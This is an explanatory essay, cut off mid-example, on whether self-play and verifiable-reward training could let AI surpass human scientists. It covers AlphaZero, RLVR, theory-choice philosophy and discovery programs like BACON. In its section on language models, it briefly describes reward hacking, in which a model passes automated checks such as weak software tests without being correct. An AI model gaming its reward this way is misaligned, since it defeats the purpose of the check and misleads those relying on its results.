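# Can AI surpass human scientists in empirical research when science has no single measure of success?

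## The question, and how a score drives improvement in games

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any person. Some of the strongest reached that level by playing against themselves millions of times and adjusting after each result, without studying any human games. Developers have since used a similar method to make language models, the programs behind chatbots, much better at mathematics and programming. The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether the method can also make AI better than human scientists at empirical research.

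Empirical research tests claims about the world by observation and experiment. A biologist who gives a drug to half of her mice and compares the two groups is doing empirical research, unlike a mathematician who proves a theorem. Empirical research differs from a game in two ways. There is no agreed rule for deciding which of two finished pieces of research is better. Researchers also have to build the conceptual framework in which they pose a question, which consists of the variables, categories and assumptions they use to describe their data.

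An example from chemistry shows how much the framework matters. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine was measured at 35.5, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. Closer measurement gave 35.46, which looked worse. Almost a century passed before researchers understood that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that differ in mass but behave alike in chemical reactions. More precise weighing could not have settled the matter while chemists assumed that all chlorine atoms were the same. The example comes from *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models).

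A metric of success is a rule that turns an outcome into a number or a verdict, so that anyone can compare two outcomes without further judgement. The scoring rules of Go are one example. When people cannot measure what they care about, they often measure a proxy, something that usually goes along with it, such as citations for scientific value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, applies the idea to science and predicts that people will exploit the metrics institutions use to evaluate research. A much-cited paper is usually useful, but papers also gain citations because their topics are fashionable or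 their authors have friends who cite them, and anyone who aims only at citations will seek them in these ways too.

### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi. Both programs use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. They learn through self-play, in which the system plays against a copy of itself.

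The central component is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose parameters, θ, start out random. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One, p, is a list of probabilities over the possible moves, used as a first guess at what to play. The other, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which follows many possible continuations from the current position. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far in the search, and moves that it has seldom tried. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search visits promising moves more often, and the program converts the visit counts into a second list of probabilities, π. Because π is based on looking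 ahead and p is not, moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p.

The program then chooses its move from π, for both players in turn, until the game is over. The rules of the game supply the result z, which in AlphaZero is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training takes positions from these games, each with its π and the final z, and adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

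l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 for a position from which the player went on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, whereas a forecast of −0.9 would have given a penalty of only 0.01. The term −πᵀ log p compares the network's initial move probabilities with those produced by the search. If the search gives two possible moves probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the network gave them 10% and 90%, the term is about 1.86. If the network's probabilities had matched the search's, it would have been 0.50, the lowest value possible in this case. The last term adds a small penalty for large parameters, with c setting its size, and makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

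The adjusted network guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. In each round, the network learns to guess immediately what the search had to work out, and the search uses the improved network to find stronger moves. Searching still gives a large advantage at the end of training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75 percent chance of winning, the final AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network can therefore always learn from stronger play than its own. But the search depends on the estimates v, which depend on z, so everything the program learns about good play ultimately comes from the rule that scores a finished game.

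After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Comparisons like this one are behind much of the hope people place in self-play, because a system that imitates its teachers tends to stop near their level. AlphaZero then showed that self-play also worked in other games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong.

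The loop needs exact rules, because the search can look ahead only if the program can work out which moves are legal and what position follows from each. It also needs to be quick and easy to repeat. The 4.9 million games in 72 hours work out at about 19 a second, and a lost game uses only computing time.

Even in Go, which people have played for thousands of years, researchers had to fix a gap in the scoring before a program could learn from it. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules that people use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, and a program that begins by playing at random will rarely settle them. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which avoids this problem.

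### The same recipe in language models

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models using human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing that second model with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks answers automatically. The language model receives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, minus a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that a program could check. The gains were modest. The smaller model's score on a test of grade-school arithmetic problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent. Models that drifted further from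 the starting point typically had lower average scores across all tests, an example of Goodhart's law.

DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported a much larger effect in *DeepSeek-R1*. The Chinese company started with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and gave it hard questions without worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers whose final result matched the known one or, for code, that passed a set of tests. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from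 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human entrant.

But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, identifies this scarcity of positive signals as a main difficulty of the method.

AlphaProof has the closest link back to games. Kohli (2026), a vice president at Google DeepMind, which built the system, describes it in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. AlphaProof joins a language model to the AlphaZero algorithm and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, together with a system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Lean gives mathematics what Go already had: exact rules for each step, attempts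 that use few resources, and a clear result.

Beyond mathematics, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains with such checks. It also notes that a model can pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak software tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited in this way in large training runs.

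### Whether experiment can play the part of the score

People who expect the recipe to carry over to empirical science point out that science already has a verifier, the experiment. An experiment can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, whoever proposed it. Kohli describes many of the hardest scientific problems as search and reasoning problems at their core, in which researchers propose hypotheses, test them against observations and discard the failures. On that description, laboratory experiments can judge a hypothesis, as the rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, were already looking ahead to protein folding and new materials, and Kohli's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's later success with proteins. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the broader claim that machines trained this way are poised to surpass people on any task a verifier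 can evaluate, and suggests that chemical or biological reagents could validate answers in the real world.

The argument can extend from small questions to conceptual frameworks, which are also valuable for the predictions they make possible. A system could in principle search over frameworks and keep the ones that predict best. Experiments are slower and more expensive than games of Go, but human scientists have to learn from the same slow experiments, and simulation and laboratory robots may reduce the cost.

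The opposing view is that a score exists only after someone has framed the problem, which is a large part of a scientist's work. Whether an experimental result counts against a theory depends on what else people assume. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury also strayed, by 43 arcseconds per century, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The discrepancy remained unexplained until 1915, when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's account of gravity. A reward for explaining anomalies within Newton's framework would have worked very well for Uranus, but for Mercury it would have encouraged building ever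 bigger telescopes to look for Vulcan.

The problem is worse when evidence takes a long time to arrive. Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543 with a model that, by the essay's account, predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's old one. A moving Earth implies a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, but nobody measured that shift until 1838. A training loop that rewarded accuracy in 1543 would have favoured the wrong theory, and one that relied on the stellar shift would have had to wait 295 years for a result. Accuracy is also only one of several criteria that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought scientists use to choose between theories. Kohli himself reports a milder form of the trouble, which he calls a "specification problem". Scientists who work with hypothesis-generating AI have to state their problem very precisely, because otherwise the system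 tends to find a solution that breaks an assumption they never wrote down.

Both sides can agree about questions that someone has already framed and a quick experiment can decide. They disagree about whether framing a question is also a search with a usable signal. The historical cases are strong evidence that big conceptual changes make poor training targets, but weaker evidence that the same is true of the everyday research that fills most journals. The essay also helps the other side by conceding that astronomers accepted a moving Earth well before 1838, without a decisive measurement. Some mixture of judgement and rules of thumb must have persuaded them. Nobody knows how to write that judgement as a reward, but a model might still learn it from the choices scientists make, much as language models learned grammar without anyone programming the rules.

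### What "surpass" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "surpass", which has at least four meanings in this debate.

- **Better scores on a set task.** This is what AlphaZero achieved in chess, and the metric settles who is ahead.
- **More results per unit of time or cost.** Kohli makes a claim of this kind for GNoME, a DeepMind system that proposed 380,000 stable materials. He estimates that it delivered 800 years' worth of scientific progress, though someone still has to make the promising candidates and test them.
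- **Results that experts judge better.** RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) observes that producing a correct finding is not terribly difficult. The hard part is finding one that is interesting and important, and researchers decide that partly by taste and fashion.
- **New frameworks that later research adopts.** Darwin's natural selection and Einstein's curved spacetime are human examples. A model that knew nothing after 1911 and arrived at general relativity would be a clear case for a machine.

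A system can surpass scientists in one of these ways and fall short in another, for instance by producing thousands of correct results that nobody needs. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They still argue that human interests, not the facts, determine which findings are significant. If they are right, greater accuracy or speed would not settle which questions are worth asking.

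The answer matters for forecasts of very fast technological change, which generally assume that AI will do research better than people and so speed up the development of better tools, including better AI. Kohli expects AI to enable dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs within five years, with scientists still in charge. If AI surpasses people only where a verifier exists, change should come fastest in software, mathematics and problems like protein structure, while experiments that take months slow progress in other fields. If it also surpasses them at forming frameworks, new technologies could arrive in many fields before anyone has studied their dangers, and RAND points out that some discoveries can be dangerous. Heidari and Mohseni also see a slower risk, that a society able to act on the world without understanding it cannot recognise or correct its mistakes and gradually cedes control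 to the systems it relies on.

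## Whether rival theories can be ranked by one score

To train a system to choose good theories the way AlphaZero learned to choose good moves, developers would need a metric that scores the better of two rival theories higher, given the evidence available at the time. Philosophers call this problem "theory choice", and they have argued for decades about whether any rule could determine which theory is better.

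### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay he published in 1977, listed five characteristics of a good theory:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was first meant to explain.
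- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to relationships nobody had noticed.

Kuhn accepted the traditional view that these criteria play a vital role in science, but he denied that they settle which theory to choose. Each one is imprecise, so two people can reasonably apply it differently, and the criteria often conflict with one another.

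Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with a stationary Earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, with the sun at the centre. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Whether Copernicus's system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system. But to explain the rough features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet instead of Ptolemy's two. This second kind of simplicity mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, but less to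 astronomers whose job was to calculate positions.

Even accuracy, the criterion Kuhn thought came closest to being decisive, can favor different theories depending on which facts are considered. Chemists once had to choose between the oxygen theory of combustion and an older theory in which burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained the weights measured in reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which of these facts was more important, and Kuhn thought chemists could disagree about this without breaking any rule of science.

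Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn meant there are too many algorithms. Each gives the criteria different weights, and nobody can show that one set of weights is correct. Replacing a vague criterion with several precise ones does not help, because scientists then have more criteria to weigh.

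Kuhn also described the criteria as values, and *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word. People can hold opposite values without either being mistaken, so the word suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. The objection matters for AI because, if some ways of weighing the criteria lead to true theories more often than others, a machine might be able to learn them from past successes and failures.

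### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

Okasha also considered a worse possibility, that no acceptable algorithm exists. He borrowed the idea from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. He treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates.

Suppose that three criteria put three theories in the following orders.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
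|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Preferring whichever of two theories does better on most criteria can leave no best theory. If the criteria are accuracy, scope and simplicity, theory A can beat B on accuracy and scope, B can beat C on accuracy and simplicity, and C can beat A on simplicity and scope. The preferences then form a cycle in which each theory loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the same pattern with three voters and credits its discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

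In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. Okasha's version of the theorem has four conditions for a rule that turns the separate rankings into an overall one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever order the theories come in on each criterion.
- Weak Pareto: a theory that beats another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the result.
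- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.

Each condition looks reasonable, but no rule can meet all four when there are three or more theories to choose from.

The independence condition is the least obvious, but an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what it rules out. Suppose four theories earn points on each criterion, from four for first place down to one for last. They rank A, B, C, D on accuracy and B, A, C, D on both simplicity and scope, so B wins with 11 points to A's 10. New data then arrive that C and D fit better than B does, which changes the accuracy ranking to A, C, D, B. B falls to 9 points, and A wins with 10. The winner has changed because of C and D, even though A and B are in the same order on every criterion as before.

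If the theorem applies to science, neither human scientists nor machines have an acceptable way to combine the criteria. But scientists do seem to choose sensibly between theories, so philosophers have looked for a reason why the theorem might not apply.

### Ways around the theorem

This problem might be avoidable in many disputes because they involve only two theories, and majority rule works well for two. Most of Kuhn's own examples involve two. Okasha replies that much ordinary science involves more than two. Climate researchers compare many models, and even a simple correlation between x and y has three candidate explanations: x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both.

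Another option is to give up non-dictatorship and let accuracy decide, using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha rejects this because it can lead to overfitting, and so does Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. Real data contain measurement errors. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but it will also fit the errors and so predict the next point badly.

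Morreau's own answer is that the unrestricted domain condition makes no sense for theories. A voter might have preferred a different candidate, but a theory that uses fewer circles than its rival does so whatever astronomers observe. Only the ranking by accuracy changes with the data. Morreau illustrates the difference with a small artificial model of science that has seven theories and two criteria. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but the possible data in the model could produce at most 511.

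Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but argues that the threat remains, because mathematicians have proved similar theorems that need much less variety. He did not know whether any of them covers the case where simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. The economist John Weymark showed him part of the answer. If there are two criteria and neither ever produces a tie, an acceptable rule can exist, but among any three theories, one criterion alone will decide at least one pair.

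Morreau also proved a limit of his own, which applies when the theories being compared are varied enough and the rule must treat all pairs with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses alike. He does not know whether real science is varied enough for the limit to apply, but he sees no reason why accuracy and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. If he is right, a single score for all of science would be a mistake even if each field had a good score of its own.

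The most promising way out is to record how much better one theory is than another, which a bare ranking leaves out. In the cycle above, A might be far more accurate than its rivals and only slightly less simple, which would make it a reasonable choice. Okasha took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that measuring strength of preference helps only if the measurements can be compared across people. For theories, the measurements have to be comparable across criteria. It would be enough to say, for example, that one theory has 10 percent less scope than another but is 15 percent more accurate.

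Bayesian statistics scores a theory by multiplying its prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable it makes the evidence). A theory with a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.5 scores 0.10, so it ranks above one with a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, which scores 0.06. The rule avoids Arrow's result, but two scientists can still start from different priors. For criteria such as fruitfulness, Okasha doubts that anyone can do more than rank the theories.

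Grading theories is a compromise between ranking and measuring them. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016) took this approach in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) develops a version of it in a working paper, *Theory choice with ordinal grading*. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion, using grades such as Good or Fair, and the theory's overall grade is the middle one. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets Good, Bad and Very Good. Both have a middle grade of Good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie because its grades are closer together. If the astronomer gives simplicity twice as much weight, Copernicus's theory wins.

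Boyer-Kassem also shows that a community's result can depend on the order in which grades are combined. In one of his examples, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. The first theory wins if each scientist first reaches an overall grade and the community then takes the middle one, but the second wins if the community first agrees on a grade for each criterion, even though the scientists' individual grades are the same.

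Degrees and grades therefore avoid Arrow's problem but not Kuhn's. Infinitely many rules meet Boyer-Kassem's basic conditions, so he adds another condition, meant to limit the effect of mistaken grades, to narrow them down to one. Even that rule doesn't specify how much weight the astronomer should give simplicity.

### Two scores that statisticians use

In some parts of science, researchers do rank hypotheses with a single number. One of the best-known scores is Akaike's criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

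AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters the researcher can adjust to fit the data, and L is the likelihood of the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. (Okasha uses ln L − k, which gives the same ranking, but with higher scores better.) Suppose a researcher has 100 noisy measurements and is choosing between a straight line, y = a + bx, with two parameters, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², with three. If ln L is −20 for the line and −18 for the parabola, their scores are 44 and 42, so the parabola ranks higher. If ln L for the parabola were only −19.5, the parabola would score 45 and rank below the line, because its better fit would not make up for the extra parameter.

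Extra parameters let a model fit the noise, so it looks more accurate than it will be on new data. Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a penalty of one unit of ln L per parameter corrects for this. But statisticians with other aims use other penalties. The Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of measurements, is stricter. In the first example, it gives 49.2 for the line and 49.8 for the parabola, so the line ranks first on the same data. Kuhn's problem of how to weigh simplicity against accuracy therefore remains, though in a much milder form.

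Minimum description length applies to a wider range of hypotheses. It chooses the hypothesis H that makes this total as small as possible:

L(H) + L(D given H)

In this formula, L is length in bits (binary digits). L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Writing out the results takes 1,000 bits. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time takes about 7 bits to state, if the choice is among whole-number percentages. A code based on this hypothesis gives likely sequences shorter labels, reducing the data to about 469 bits and making the total about 476. A "hypothesis" that lists all the tosses leaves nothing else to record, but is about 1,000 bits long. Theories that explain too little therefore score worse, as do theories that only repeat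 the data.

Both scores require everyone to agree first on which data the theories must explain. The likelihoods that two models assign to different sets of measurements are not comparable. The chemists who argued about oxygen and phlogiston disagreed about which facts a theory had to explain, since each side could point to facts that the other theory did not explain.

The scores also depend on a fixed set of variables. A researcher who compares a line with a parabola has already decided that x and y are the right things to measure. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example from medicine. William Farr studied London's cholera outbreak of 1849 and found that fewer people died in districts higher above the Thames. He thought this was because bad air collected in low places. The pattern was real, but it existed because low districts were closer to the contaminated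 river. A program trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have identified a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind. In 1854 the physician John Snow came much closer by recording which company supplied each house with water. With that new variable, a simple comparison of death rates was very informative.

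Description length allows a hypothesis to introduce new concepts as long as they shorten the whole description, but that length depends on the language used. Chlorine's atomic weight has a short explanation in a language with a word for isotopes, and a much longer one in the language of 1815 chemistry. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by no more than a fixed amount. That amount matters less as data accumulate, but new frameworks usually have to compete when few data support them. No general method can find the shortest description, so any practical system also has to approximate it.

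### Which assumption a failed prediction refutes

Experiments do not offer a simpler metric, because a failed prediction is not enough to reject a theory, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906. To predict where Uranus will be, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, T, but also other assumptions, such as a complete list of the bodies that pull on the planet, A₁, and a reliable telescope, A₂. If T, A₁ and A₂ together imply an observation that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not show which.

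Newton's laws seemed to fail for Uranus because the list of known bodies was incomplete, and adding Neptune saved them. Le Verrier tried the same solution for Mercury in 1859 when he proposed the planet Vulcan, but this time the laws were wrong. The error was only about 0.012 of a degree per century, so its size did not show that the laws were at fault. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* describes how a determined Newtonian could have kept defending the theory after failing to find Vulcan. A cloud of cosmic dust might be hiding the planet, or an unknown magnetic field might be disturbing the instruments. Each idea would have been worth testing, because finding such a cloud or field would have been another triumph for Newton's theory.

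Akaike's criterion could also have misled astronomers about Mercury. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the planet's motion would make sense if the force of gravity fell with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. This change added one parameter and removed the whole discrepancy, so it would have scored very well on Mercury's data alone. It turned out not to fit the Moon's motion. General relativity, which Einstein later reached by rethinking space and time, was not available to score in 1894.

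The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away past failures. Adding Neptune was progressive because it predicted where observers would find an unknown planet. The search for Vulcan also began with a bold prediction, but no sighting was confirmed.

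Lakatos's test comes closer to a usable metric than bare falsification does, because new predictions that come true can be counted. But it sets no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, since such a programme can recover. One of Lakatos's own examples is Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole numbers. Its supporters blamed impurities for chlorine's weight of about 35.5. When no chemical reaction could remove the impurities, they suggested that the weights might be simple fractions, but more precise measurements made the fractions look less simple. By the end of the nineteenth century, an AI system rewarded according to Lakatos's test would probably have abandoned the hypothesis. Yet Prout's supporters were right that numbers close to whole ones lay behind chlorine's weight, though wrong to blame impurities, because about three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close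 to 35 and the rest have a mass close to 37.

### Whether training on verifiable rewards suits science badly

Patel concludes from these cases that developers cannot easily use verifiable rewards to train a system to make big conceptual breakthroughs, because it can take decades or centuries to find out whether a theory is right. He also thinks a society of AI scientists would need stubborn individuals with unusual biases who keep working on unpopular research programmes for decades in case those programmes turn out to be right.

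Some of Patel's history is imprecise. He writes that Copernicus's model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, but Kuhn says only that it was no more accurate. On Kuhn's account, a reward for accuracy in 1543 would have given little reason to choose one model over the other. Patel also says that Copernicus's theory was not simpler, because Copernicus rejected one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices and had to add small circles to replace it. That may be true of the full calculations, but Kuhn thought the theory was simpler in the sense that persuaded Kepler and Galileo.

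More importantly, Patel overstates how long the evidence took to arrive. Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. As Patel notes, this model did as well as Copernicus's at explaining the planets' backward motion and the phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610. Patel says that someone who relied only on falsification would not have known Brahe was wrong until the stars' yearly shift was measured in 1838. But in 1728 James Bradley, while looking for that shift, found a different one, which occurs because the Earth is moving and light takes time to travel. The wait after Copernicus was therefore about 185 years, not 295. That is still too long for any training loop, so the correction does not make the metric usable.

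The cases are less persuasive as a guide to science in general. Philosophers remember them because the obvious test gave the wrong answer, and the more accurate theory may have won in many disputes that are now forgotten. Reinforcement learning can also work with a reward that is sometimes wrong, as long as better choices receive higher rewards on average. It is hard to tell whether predictive accuracy would be a good enough reward for choosing between frameworks because, as Djajadikerta notes, history contains only a limited number of such changes to study. There are far more cases within established frameworks, where scores like Akaike's work best.

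The main reply to Patel is that human scientists have no such metric either, yet they have made enormous progress. Kuhn recognised that his own view raised the question of how they do this. He answered that scientists in a field share a long training, and that their collective judgement can be trusted even though no rule determines what each of them should choose. The lack of a metric is therefore not enough to show that people will stay ahead of AI. They would also need some advantage that machines cannot acquire, even by learning from scientists' choices.

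Variety could be one such advantage. Kuhn thought Copernicus's work might have been forgotten if Kepler or someone else had not found reasons other than accuracy to pursue it. A community whose members weigh the criteria differently will explore several theories at once, while many copies of one AI model, trained on the same reward, might all pursue the same theory. But developers could give the copies different weightings, which may be easier than persuading a human scientist to spend a career on an unpopular idea. Djajadikerta suggests running groups of AI agents under different research conditions to see which groups come up with new concepts.

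AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players by learning from the results of games against itself, not from human games. Its success therefore doesn't show that AI can surpass scientists at choosing between theories if it has to learn how to do so from them. Such an AI may become as good as scientists, but it will need some other source of feedback to become better.

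## Forming the concepts: cases from history and the programs that imitate them

Scores such as Akaike's criterion can compare theories only after someone has chosen the variables. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that rediscover famous laws of physics and chemistry. These programs help show where the concepts in a discovery come from, because anyone can check what the designers supplied and what the program worked out.

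### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide scientific work into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, scientists specify a function to optimise. They choose its inputs and outputs, and how to measure the distance between an output and the right answer. In predicting a protein's shape, for example, the input is the protein's sequence of amino acids (the units that make it up), the output is a three-dimensional structure, and the error is how far the predicted positions are from the true ones. Solving such a problem can take years of engineering, but everyone knows from the start what would count as success.

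The hard problem is coming up with a problem like this in the first place. Battleday and Gershman break it into two parts. Domain specification means deciding which phenomena a theory has to explain. Constraint specification means deciding which constraints the theory has to satisfy, given what scientists already know. Once both are settled, the remaining problem is an easy one, searching for the theory.

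Scientists rarely do this only once. They may find that their theory contradicts itself, or that it could explain more than they expected, and then they change the domain or the constraints and search again. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked this way in the 1850s and 1860s. He began with a narrow set of Michael Faraday's observations about magnets and electric currents, and pictured magnetism as tiny whirlpools, or vortices, in an invisible medium. This let him calculate magnetic forces with the equations of mechanics. But neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current, so Maxwell let them move through conductors and extended the theory to currents. He then extended it to static electricity and light, and physicists kept his equations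 after they had dropped the vortices.

A problem with the model led Maxwell to widen the domain, and the wider domain then forced him to change the model. Battleday and Gershman knew of no program that imitates this discovery. Their main criticism of the programs that imitate other discoveries is that the designers fixed the domain and the constraints in advance.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

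BACON is a series of programs named after the philosopher Francis Bacon. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that the third version had rediscovered several laws, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go around once. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the three basic rules of the fourth version:

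- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, multiply them.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

The following table applies these rules to four planets, with distances measured in multiples of the Earth's.

| Planet | D | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
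| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so in a third step it multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. For Jupiter, 5.20³ is about 140.6 and 11.86² is about 140.7, so the ratio is about 1.

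Kepler himself took much longer. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes Kepler's recollection that he thought of the rule on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation, and returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. Kepler believed that God had planned the universe geometrically, and he had tried to explain the sizes of the orbits with nested geometric solids and with musical harmonies. BACON had no such explanations to consider because its table had only two columns.

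Some people also find the law quickly once they have the right columns. In an experiment described in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. Choosing those columns depended on an earlier change of framework, because an astronomer who accepted Ptolemy's Earth-centred system would have had no reason to compare these two quantities.

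Heeffer also objects to the data that BACON's designers used. The first version received three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. These numbers fit Kepler's law exactly, but Heeffer points out that they also fit this formula:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

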